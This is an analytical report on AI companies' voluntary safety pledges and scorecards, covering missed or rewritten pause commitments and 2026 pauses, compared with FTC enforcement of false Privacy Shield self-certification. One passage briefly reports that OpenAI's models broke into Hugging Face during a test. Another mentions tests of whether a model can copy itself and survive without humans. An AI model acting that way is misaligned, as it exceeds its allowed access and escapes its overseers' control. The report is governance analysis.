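Five developers with frameworks appear in both the Index and the study by Stelling and colleagues, ranked in the same order except for Meta and Google DeepMind. This agreement provides less confirmation than independent rankings would, because the institute took its framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI.

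### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores would misrepresent a company that ignored its excellent framework, or one that took careful precautions but published little about them. They mention xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a report on its testing, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Their criteria also assess whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

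The Index goes further than the framework, but its indicators draw on three quite different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Examples of indicators | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a policy | The four framework indicators; the quality of the whistleblowing policy | The company |
| A company's account of its practice | Tests for dangerous abilities; monitoring of models used internally | The company's reports and survey answers |
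| Conduct or products that outsiders can observe | Benchmark results; safety incidents; treatment of whistleblowers; positions on new laws | Researchers, journalists and court cases |

A company's account of its own tests is still a self-declaration, even when a scorecard classifies it as practice. For example, the evidence sheets describe Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own survey answer. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

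A company's conduct can contradict its policy. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other efforts to suppress dissent. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no framework, yet both got a C- for Current Harms, well above Meta and xAI, which have one. Frameworks can still be useful, because they deal with catastrophes that have not happened, while Current Harms deals with damage that has. But a good framework grade is poor evidence about a company's products today. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told business readers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

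Framework grades also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Index's evidence sheets use version 3.2, from the end of April. According to METR's *Published company policies*, version 3.3 followed in May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and Anthropic has since moved to version 3.4.

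### Objections to the scorecards

Nobody outside the institute can recalculate the Index, because the reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are secret. On Safety Frameworks, reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for having safety teams, which the domain's definition does not mention. This is partly why those two got a D- and DeepSeek an F, although all three signed the same Chinese safety pledge and none has a safety framework of its own. A single reviewer can also change a company's overall letter grade. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI by a full letter there, its overall score would rise by 1 / (7 × 6), or about 0.024, from 2.28 to about 2.30, which would restore its C+.

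The institute says discretion lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical, but concedes that it makes grading less consistent. It publishes the evidence sheets, so readers can grade the companies themselves, but they can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. Publishing the spread of grades without reviewers' names would show this. Stelling and colleagues' 780 scores are easier to check because they published a quotation and their reasoning for each one.

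The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the grades, is also a campaigning organization. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and invites readers to take action. Fortune (2025) reported that when the Winter 2025 grades came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the companies' poor results on a lack of regulation. Some indicators reflect the same outlook. Under Information Sharing, reviewers see whether a company supports AI safety laws, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

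The institute replies that independent experts set the grades and that it chose people without conflicts of interest. But its staff choose the domains those experts grade, and they included Existential Safety while acknowledging that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's about 2.4, a C+. The top four companies would stay in the same order. The choice of domains therefore lowers grades across the industry more than it favours one leading company over another.

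Like the White House scorecard, the Index tends to reward disclosure. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey took the bottom four places. They may have lost marks for not answering, or the companies with the least to report may have been the least willing to answer. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when it stopped answering the survey, but its F for Current Harms rests largely on reports that Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including minors. Chinese companies may also publish fewer voluntary policies because they are accountable to regulators instead, so the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules.

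The Seoul signatories have less reason to complain, since they promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments. But disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use earlier, while companies that had disclosed nothing avoided that criticism.

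Finally, graders choose their own standards. In an earlier exercise, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored company policies against 42 practices that the British government had proposed, and the best company met 82% of them. The highest score Stelling and colleagues gave was 34%. The two groups read different documents at different times, but their choice of standard probably explains much of the gap. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes another standard, with seven criteria and grades from A to F.

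Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately set an aspirational standard to show how far AI companies are from what people expect of other dangerous industries. Their 54% figure helps answer the objection that the standard is unrealistic, because it uses only provisions that AI companies have already published. A harder problem is that SaferAI, as the paper discloses, helped write G42's framework, which then came third. SaferAI may have given good advice, but a high score partly measures how closely a framework matches SaferAI's idea of what one should be. Stelling and colleagues assume that such frameworks also reduce risk, but do not test this.

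### Whether companies improved after being graded

Companies' scores have not generally improved. Anthropic had the top grade, a C+, in the summer of 2025 and the same grade a year later. Scores for the frameworks' text have also been flat. SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% and Meta 22% in July 2025, and Stelling and colleagues gave them 34% and 21% that December.

Meta's earlier rise looks like better evidence that companies respond to their grades, but either of two other changes could have raised its score. SaferAI scored Meta at only 14% in 2024, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta published its framework between that rating and the next, when the Seoul deadline fell due. In the same period, SaferAI switched from grading all of a company's public documents to grading only its framework.

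Whistleblowing policies allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that OpenAI was the only company that had published its policy. A year later, Anthropic had published one too. The grading may have prompted Anthropic to publish, but California had meanwhile passed a law requiring frontier developers to disclose safety information, and Anthropic may have had reasons of its own. The other companies in the Index still had not published their policies, despite facing the same public criticism.

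Companies also copy one another without prompting from graders. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but both companies published their frameworks before the first AI Safety Index came out in November 2024.

The institute now lists changes that each company could make to raise its grade "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or a full framework. These lists allow a better test of whether grading influences companies. If companies make the listed changes sooner than similar changes that no grader has requested and no law requires, grading probably contributed.

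## Safety promises that companies missed or rewrote

A scorecard that grades only a company's latest document can miss a promise that the company deleted from an earlier one. The reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index also looked at earlier commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or removed a commitment to pause development at a danger threshold, and called this "moving the goalposts". Companies also missed some promises that specified a date or an amount.

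### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required safeguards for each level. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that attackers other than states were unlikely to steal them. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy.

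Anthropic could change both the thresholds and the safeguards in its policy, and the policy's change log records several changes before the major one. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It put the level 3 safeguards into effect later that month.

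Anthropic gave a reason each time. It argued, for instance, that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, so theft by a few employees would add little to the risk. That may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy still promises a delay in two situations, but not in a third.

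| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs |
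| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing about delay |

"Highly capable" here means, for now, that a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. A close race rules out the first row, and a single careless rival rules out the second, so the third row probably describes the industry most of the time. Anthropic decides which row applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

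In exchange, the company took on duties that outsiders can check more easily. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When a report covers highly capable models and the published text omits important details, an outside reviewer must publicly assess the fuller version. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the trust that oversees it must approve the report.

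### Reasons for the change, and objections

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial took so much time that more powerful models were available before it ended. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for a single company to implement. RAND describes its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it preferred to change the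 text openly rather than define the later levels so that they were easy to meet, which would have technically kept the promise.

However, Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it could have made the same argument about unilateral restraint when it made the promise. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

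An insider defended the change in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answering that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had given up its freedom to revise the policy by "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in that way.

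The older texts support the defence only in part. Version 1.0 allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added the broader warning about a rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Someone who relied on the policy in its first year therefore had much less warning than the defence suggests.

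### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI had made its promise conditional on rivals ten months before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

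OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced those ratings with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do. A new clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but the clause has conditions that Anthropic's version 3.0 lacks. OpenAI has to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

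For the Critical level, the most dangerous one, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt on its own. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Google DeepMind made only a loose promise in its first framework, in May 2024. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold or add further protocols. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In its first framework, published that same month, Meta committed to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce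 the risk. Meta revised the framework in April 2026, and the Index's reviewers counted Meta among the four companies that had retreated.

Each company's reasoning is plausible on its own, but if two developers each promise to hold back only when the other does, both can race ahead without breaking their promises. Anthropic writes that the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments, and it mentions national regulation as one way to do this.

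### Promises with a date or an amount

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, but did not publish the total or say how it would spread the 20% over that period. The promise was also smaller than it looked, because "to date" left out any computing OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by July 2023, the team was due 200, or 50 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI's use later grew to 5,000 units a year, the team's share would be 1%.

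The evidence of a shortfall came from insiders. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into the pledge's four years. Outsiders could not check the sources' account against OpenAI's records, and the pledge included no remedy for a breach.

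Under the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model within their scope. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying subscribers without a model card, the usual document describing a model's limits and safety tests. Journalists noticed within days. Google answered that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available.

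The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It ran to six pages and did not mention Google DeepMind's safety framework, which disappointed several outside experts. Google made the model generally available in June, so by its own reading the card was early. But the White House text refers to public releases, and it is hard to describe a product that subscribers can pay to use as anything but public. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Under both pledges, no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

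xAI's promise was the simplest of the three. When the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025, xAI published an eight-page safety framework marked as a draft and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out that the new deadline, 10 May, had passed with nothing published, and the technology site TechCrunch reported it. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July with only the draft in place. The finished framework came out on 20 August, 102 days late.

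The public learned about OpenAI's shortfall only after ten months and a resignation. xAI missed a public deadline, so anyone could see the lapse, but it still took more than three further months to deliver. Google published its model card sooner, though it had always said that one was coming.

### Pauses that companies did make

Companies have also made sacrifices for safety. In 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

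On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20%. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign.

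OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its post *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

The 2025 framework called for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never officially rated Astra as Critical while also rating its safeguards as inadequate, so a full halt was never required. Some work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI could fairly say that it applied strict controls before it was certain of the danger, as a cautious company should. A critic could say that it delayed the Critical rating until the rating no longer required anything. The public record fits both accounts, because OpenAI ran most of the tests, made the rating and judged the safeguards.

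It is also hard to tell how much the framework influenced the two-week pause. OpenAI linked the pause to a July incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and it might have stopped to repair its systems after that even without a framework. The update that OpenAI had expected to make before any model reached the Critical level was still in progress on 18 August.

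### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

While OpenAI was pausing work in August, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had put it off by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to secure its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

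Outsiders could verify very little of this. The original start date, the new one and the reason for the change all come from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Pretraining happens inside data centres, and delaying it affects no product that customers can already use. According to the essay, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If that access covers training plans and computing logs, these evaluators could confirm both dates.

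*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The two judgements are compatible, since Amodei was describing how far the pause would set Anthropic back and the forecasters were estimating its effect on the world. That effect is smaller because rivals will not wait and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues.

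The estimate also supports Anthropic's argument that restraint by one company achieves little, although the forecasters draw a different conclusion from it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

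Amodei presented the delay as the company's own initiative, not as something its policy required. Nine months before the delay, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to hold back models, so nobody could have accused it of breaking its word if it had started training in November as planned. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether promises change behaviour, but it suggests that a company can have other reasons to slow down.

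### Promises that their author can amend

A company that promises to pause at a threshold, but can rewrite the promise at any time, can stay compliant by either pausing or changing the text. Larkfield, the invented company, promised not to release a model that answers more than 20 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. On 2 April, its new model answers 27 correctly, with the launch planned for 16 April. On 3 April, Larkfield raises the limit to 30, and it launches on schedule without breaking any rule then in force. Because Larkfield can always change the limit before a launch, a perfect record of compliance is almost no evidence that it would ever hold back a model.

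If Larkfield had to give 90 days' notice before weakening its rules, the new limit would apply from 2 July, and a launch on 16 April would be a breach. The promise would then guarantee a delay, giving employees, customers and lawmakers time to object. Larkfield could exempt changes that make the rules stricter, so that they could take effect immediately.

A company could still give notice as soon as it expected trouble. Anthropic doubted it could provide the safeguards its policy required at higher levels, and it rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels. A 90-day notice rule would have delayed version 3.0 until late May 2026 but not prevented it. Currently, Anthropic's board must approve any change, and the company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice. It issued four more versions by 8 July, less than five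 months after version 3.0.

A published change log gives critics dates to compare, though it cannot stop a company from weakening a promise. Without Anthropic's log, outsiders could not see that the company narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied it. The log is less helpful on version 3.0, which it describes only as "a comprehensive rewrite", with a link to an explanation elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules, gives the company 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons. Under a rule like that, Larkfield could raise its limit on 3 April, launch on 16 April and not explain itself until 3 May.

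## Privacy Shield and false claims of self-certification

Since 2000, thousands of American companies have publicly declared that they follow privacy principles agreed between the United States and the European Union. As with AI safety pledges, companies join voluntarily and mostly certify their own compliance. But false declarations can break US law, and the FTC has brought dozens of cases over them.

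### Three versions of one arrangement

EU law restricts companies from sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. The United States had no general privacy law that met this standard, so the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce agreed that an American company could receive Europeans' data if it declared that it followed seven principles. The principles required it to tell people how it used their data, give them a choice, and make sure that anyone it passed the data to protected it. It also had to keep the data secure, use it only for suitable purposes, let people see it, and give them a way to pursue complaints.

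| Arrangement | In force | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000 to October 2015 | The EU's highest court struck it down |
| Privacy Shield | August 2016 to July 2020 | The same court struck it down |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Still in force |

According to Jacobson, Kiosse and colleagues, the court's objections in the first ruling included US authorities' broad access to electronic communications. The second ruling also concerned issues other than the principles that companies had to follow. Companies' broken promises were not the main reason for either ruling.

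Under Safe Harbor, a company certified itself to the Commerce Department, which put it on a public list. The company had to renew each year, state its commitment in a public privacy policy, and name an independent body to handle complaints. According to IAPP's *The plain truth about Safe Harbor*, the European Commission's toughest criticism was that no regulator scrutinised these declarations.

Before listing a company, the Commerce Department now reads its draft privacy policy and asks the complaints body whether the company has registered. By July 2024, the Department had admitted more than 2,800 companies and rejected 33 applications, according to the European Commission's *First periodic review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2024). It moves companies that fail to renew to a public list of inactive members, which gives the reason. These checks cover documents, so the Department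 still relies on a company's word about how it handles data.

The EU's General Court upheld the present framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). A later US Supreme Court ruling, Trump v. Slaughter, cast doubt on the FTC's independence from the president. The privacy campaign group noyb argued that this has major implications for the framework (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). In November 2026, officials on both sides said that it did not threaten the framework (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

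### The test for deception

No US law requires a company to follow the seven principles. But section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and a company that falsely says it follows them may be deceiving its customers. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three elements that it looks for in every deception case:

- The company made a representation, left something out, or engaged in a practice that is likely to mislead.
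- It would be likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. If reasonable people could take a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But a seller isn't liable for every foolish misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The agency generally ignores boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, though calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" went too far. An opinion can be deceptive if the seller doesn't honestly hold it, or if consumers would reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

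The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies would be unlikely to advertise something they thought consumers didn't care about. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. Its examples of deception include failing to perform promised services, so a broken promise can count as deception, as can a false statement of fact.

The claim "We participate in the Privacy Shield" is easy to test in this way. It is express, a reasonable reader would take it to mean that the company is a current member, and the FTC presumes that it matters. A vaguer statement such as "We care about your privacy" would probably count as an empty boast.

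### Orders, fines and refunds

Most of these cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding terms, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The order forbids the company to repeat the misrepresentation. It also requires the company to keep records showing its compliance, report to the FTC and give a copy of the order to the employees responsible for carrying it out.

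Some orders go further and require an outside check on a company that had vouched for itself. The FTC alleged that CafePress, an online retailer, had failed to secure customers' data and covered up a major breach. The order requires CafePress to have a third party assess its security and to give the FTC a copy of the assessment that can be made public.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception, but it can seek a fine if the company later breaks an FTC order. In a letter to the European Commission, the FTC (2023) put the maximum at $50,120 per violation, or per day for a continuing one. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for breaking an earlier order. It had sold targeted advertising using data that people gave it for account security, and its practices affected more than 140 million customers.

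Refunds for a first violation are also hard to get. A legal guide from the ANA (2025), an advertisers' association, explains that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court to stop an unlawful practice. For decades, courts also used this section to make companies repay what they had gained, but the Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) that the section doesn't allow this.

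The FTC still has a slower route to refunds. It must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek money for a first violation if the company broke a specific rule, such as the one on children's online privacy. It can seek fines, too, if a company knew that the agency had already found the same practice deceptive in a contested case. Settled cases don't count, so even a long series of consent orders is of limited use as a threat to other companies. A company may still agree to pay as part of a settlement.

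### Sixty-five cases

The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 65 cases through mid-2023, 39 under Safe Harbor and 26 under Privacy Shield. At least six concerned how companies handled data. Three of these, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, date from the Safe Harbor years, and the other three were against Twitter, CafePress and Flo, the maker of a fertility-tracking app. According to the FTC's 2023 letter, many of the other cases involved companies that claimed membership after letting it lapse or without ever finishing their applications.

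Global Data Vault joined Privacy Shield in 2017, but its membership lapsed because it didn't take the steps needed to renew, according to InfoLawGroup's *FTC Continues to Enforce Privacy Policy Promises* (2019). The FTC alleged that the company's privacy policy still claimed participation. Anyone could have refuted that claim by checking the Commerce Department's online list of participants. The settlement forbids Global Data Vault to misrepresent its participation in Privacy Shield or in any other privacy or security programme run by a government or a self-regulatory body.

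Even a claim that certification is under way can be deceptive. Legal Newsline reported that ReadyTech, a training company, settled over a statement that it was "in the process" of certifying.

The case against Flo needed much more evidence. Flo had promised to keep its users' health information private, but the FTC alleged that it shared such information with outside providers of data analysis, including Facebook and Google. The Commerce Department's list could not have exposed this, because a company could be a member and still share the data. Someone had to find out what the app sent, to whom, and whether users had received the notice and choice that the principles require. The FTC alleged violations of four of the seven principles. Its order required Flo to notify the affected users and tell the recipients to destroy the data.

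The FTC brought only ten of the 39 Safe Harbor cases before October 2013. The other 29 followed in 2014 and 2015, after the European Commission raised concerns in November 2013 about how the United States administered and enforced the programme. The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered, since companies had been making false claims for years.

Even when the FTC acted, it sometimes overlooked more serious problems. In 2009, it pursued Directors Desk for claiming a membership that had lapsed, but took no action over how the company dealt with complaints. According to later testimony by Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, the company had failed to tell customers who would handle their complaints, and the body it had chosen charged $4,000 just to file one.

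In its 2023 letter, the FTC said it would concentrate on companies that break the principles and leave most membership problems to the Commerce Department. A year into the new framework, the FTC was investigating several members but had issued no decisions. The Commerce Department had found no breaches of the principles, but it had mainly searched the web and social media, where it was unlikely to find a case like Flo's.

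Complaints from the public have not filled this gap. One dispute service, BBB National Programs, received 87 complaints from Europeans in the framework's first year, and only two were eligible. Low numbers could mean that companies behave well, but people also rarely know what a company has done with their data.

### How many claims were false

Galexia carried out the most detailed outside check of Safe Harbor, reported in *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008). It downloaded the Commerce Department's list on 17 October 2008, looked for each company's privacy policy, and removed companies that failed a series of basic tests.

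| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (Entries on the list) | | 1,597 |
| Duplicate or irrelevant entry | 26 | 1,571 |
| Membership not current | 462 | 1,109 |
| Policy unreachable, or silent on Safe Harbor | 184 | 925 |
| No information on who handles complaints | 279 | 646 |
| Complaints body too expensive for consumers | 107 | 539 |
| False claim about a complaints body or privacy programme, or a closed one | 34 | 505 |
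| Policy available only on request or with a password | 151 | 354 |
| Misleading seal or claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Only 348 of the 1,109 current members, or 31%, passed every test. Some of the tests are debatable, since Connolly decided what counted as affordable, and a company might have had a reason to put a policy about employees' data behind a password. Counting every company excluded for those two reasons as compliant would raise the total to at most 606, or 55%. But the study tested only the principle on enforcement and complaints, so a company could pass and still misuse data.

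Connolly also found 206 companies that publicly claimed to be members when they were not, and kept dated copies of their claims. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date, and the oldest was from June 2003. The study started from the official list, so it probably missed many companies that had never applied.

Twenty-four companies exaggerated what membership meant by saying that the Commerce Department or the EU had certified them, when they had certified themselves. This makes ISO and IEC's objection to the word "self-certification" seem sensible.

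In 2009, the year after the study, the FTC settled with six companies that had let their memberships lapse. Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* suggests that Galexia's report may have prompted the cases, though the reason for them is unclear. Six cases are equivalent to about 3% of the 206 false claims, and none of the six companies had to pay anything. A company that neglected to update its website therefore had little reason to worry about FTC enforcement.

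The number of false claims continued to rise. In *EU/US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2013) told a committee of the European Parliament that Galexia had counted 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013. But the programme had also grown. In 2008, there were 206 false claims and 1,109 current members, so about one claim in six was false if every member advertised its status. Connolly put the proportion for 2013 at one in seven, and the European Commission's estimate that year was about 10%.

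In 2008, Connolly found a public privacy policy for about 74% of the companies on the list. By 2013, more than 90% of members had one, but more than 30% still didn't tell consumers who would handle their complaints. These figures don't measure whether companies treated data any better.

### When the certifier doesn't check

Many companies also displayed a seal from a private certifier, but a seal did not guarantee that a company's claim was true. Of the 206 companies that Connolly caught falsely claiming membership in 2008, 36 had a certifier vouching for their Safe Harbor status. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe, which checked websites' privacy practices for a fee and told the public that it repeated the check every year.

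In November 2014, the FTC announced a case against TRUSTe itself, alleging that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients describe it as a non-profit organisation after it became a for-profit company in 2008. Connolly had reported the false non-profit claims in December 2008, almost six years before the FTC acted.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to file detailed reports. It said it had carried out most of its reviews. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes. Outsiders could not easily discover the missed reviews, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done the review.

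In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, the economist Benjamin Edelman had already examined whether the seal identified better websites. He checked which of more than 500,000 leading sites had TRUSTe's seal and compared this with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Visitors who knew nothing else about a site therefore had more reason to be wary if it carried the seal.

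Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that a lenient certificate attracts the wrong applicants. A dubious site has a stronger reason to apply than a famous shop because it gains much more from a seal, and if the certifier checks little, it has a good chance of succeeding. The published version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, reports that the difference persists even when the comparison is limited to complex commercial sites. A stricter rival seal, BBBOnline, didn't show the same problem.

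TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion. It said it turned away 12% of applicants on average and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website. If so, certification may have improved individual sites even though certified sites were worse as a group. Edelman's comparison can't rule this out, because it doesn't show what the sites were like before they applied. SiteAdvisor also measured something different from privacy, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. But a visitor who took the seal as a sign that a site was safer than average would still have been wrong.

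### What carries over to AI pledges

The FTC could use the same legal test against an AI company that lied about keeping a safety pledge. The test doesn't require an official programme, and the FTC has already applied it to false claims about AI products. In March 2026, the FTC proposed a settlement with the dating service OkCupid over allegations that the company had shared users' personal information with an unrelated AI company, contrary to its privacy policy. But Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the proposed order, unlike many earlier ones, doesn't require a continuing compliance programme.

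Most of the membership cases depended on an official register, annual renewal and a common set of principles. The White House and Seoul pledges have named signatories, but nobody keeps an official register that removes companies when they stop complying. Signatories do not have to renew their pledges, and each developer writes its own safety framework.

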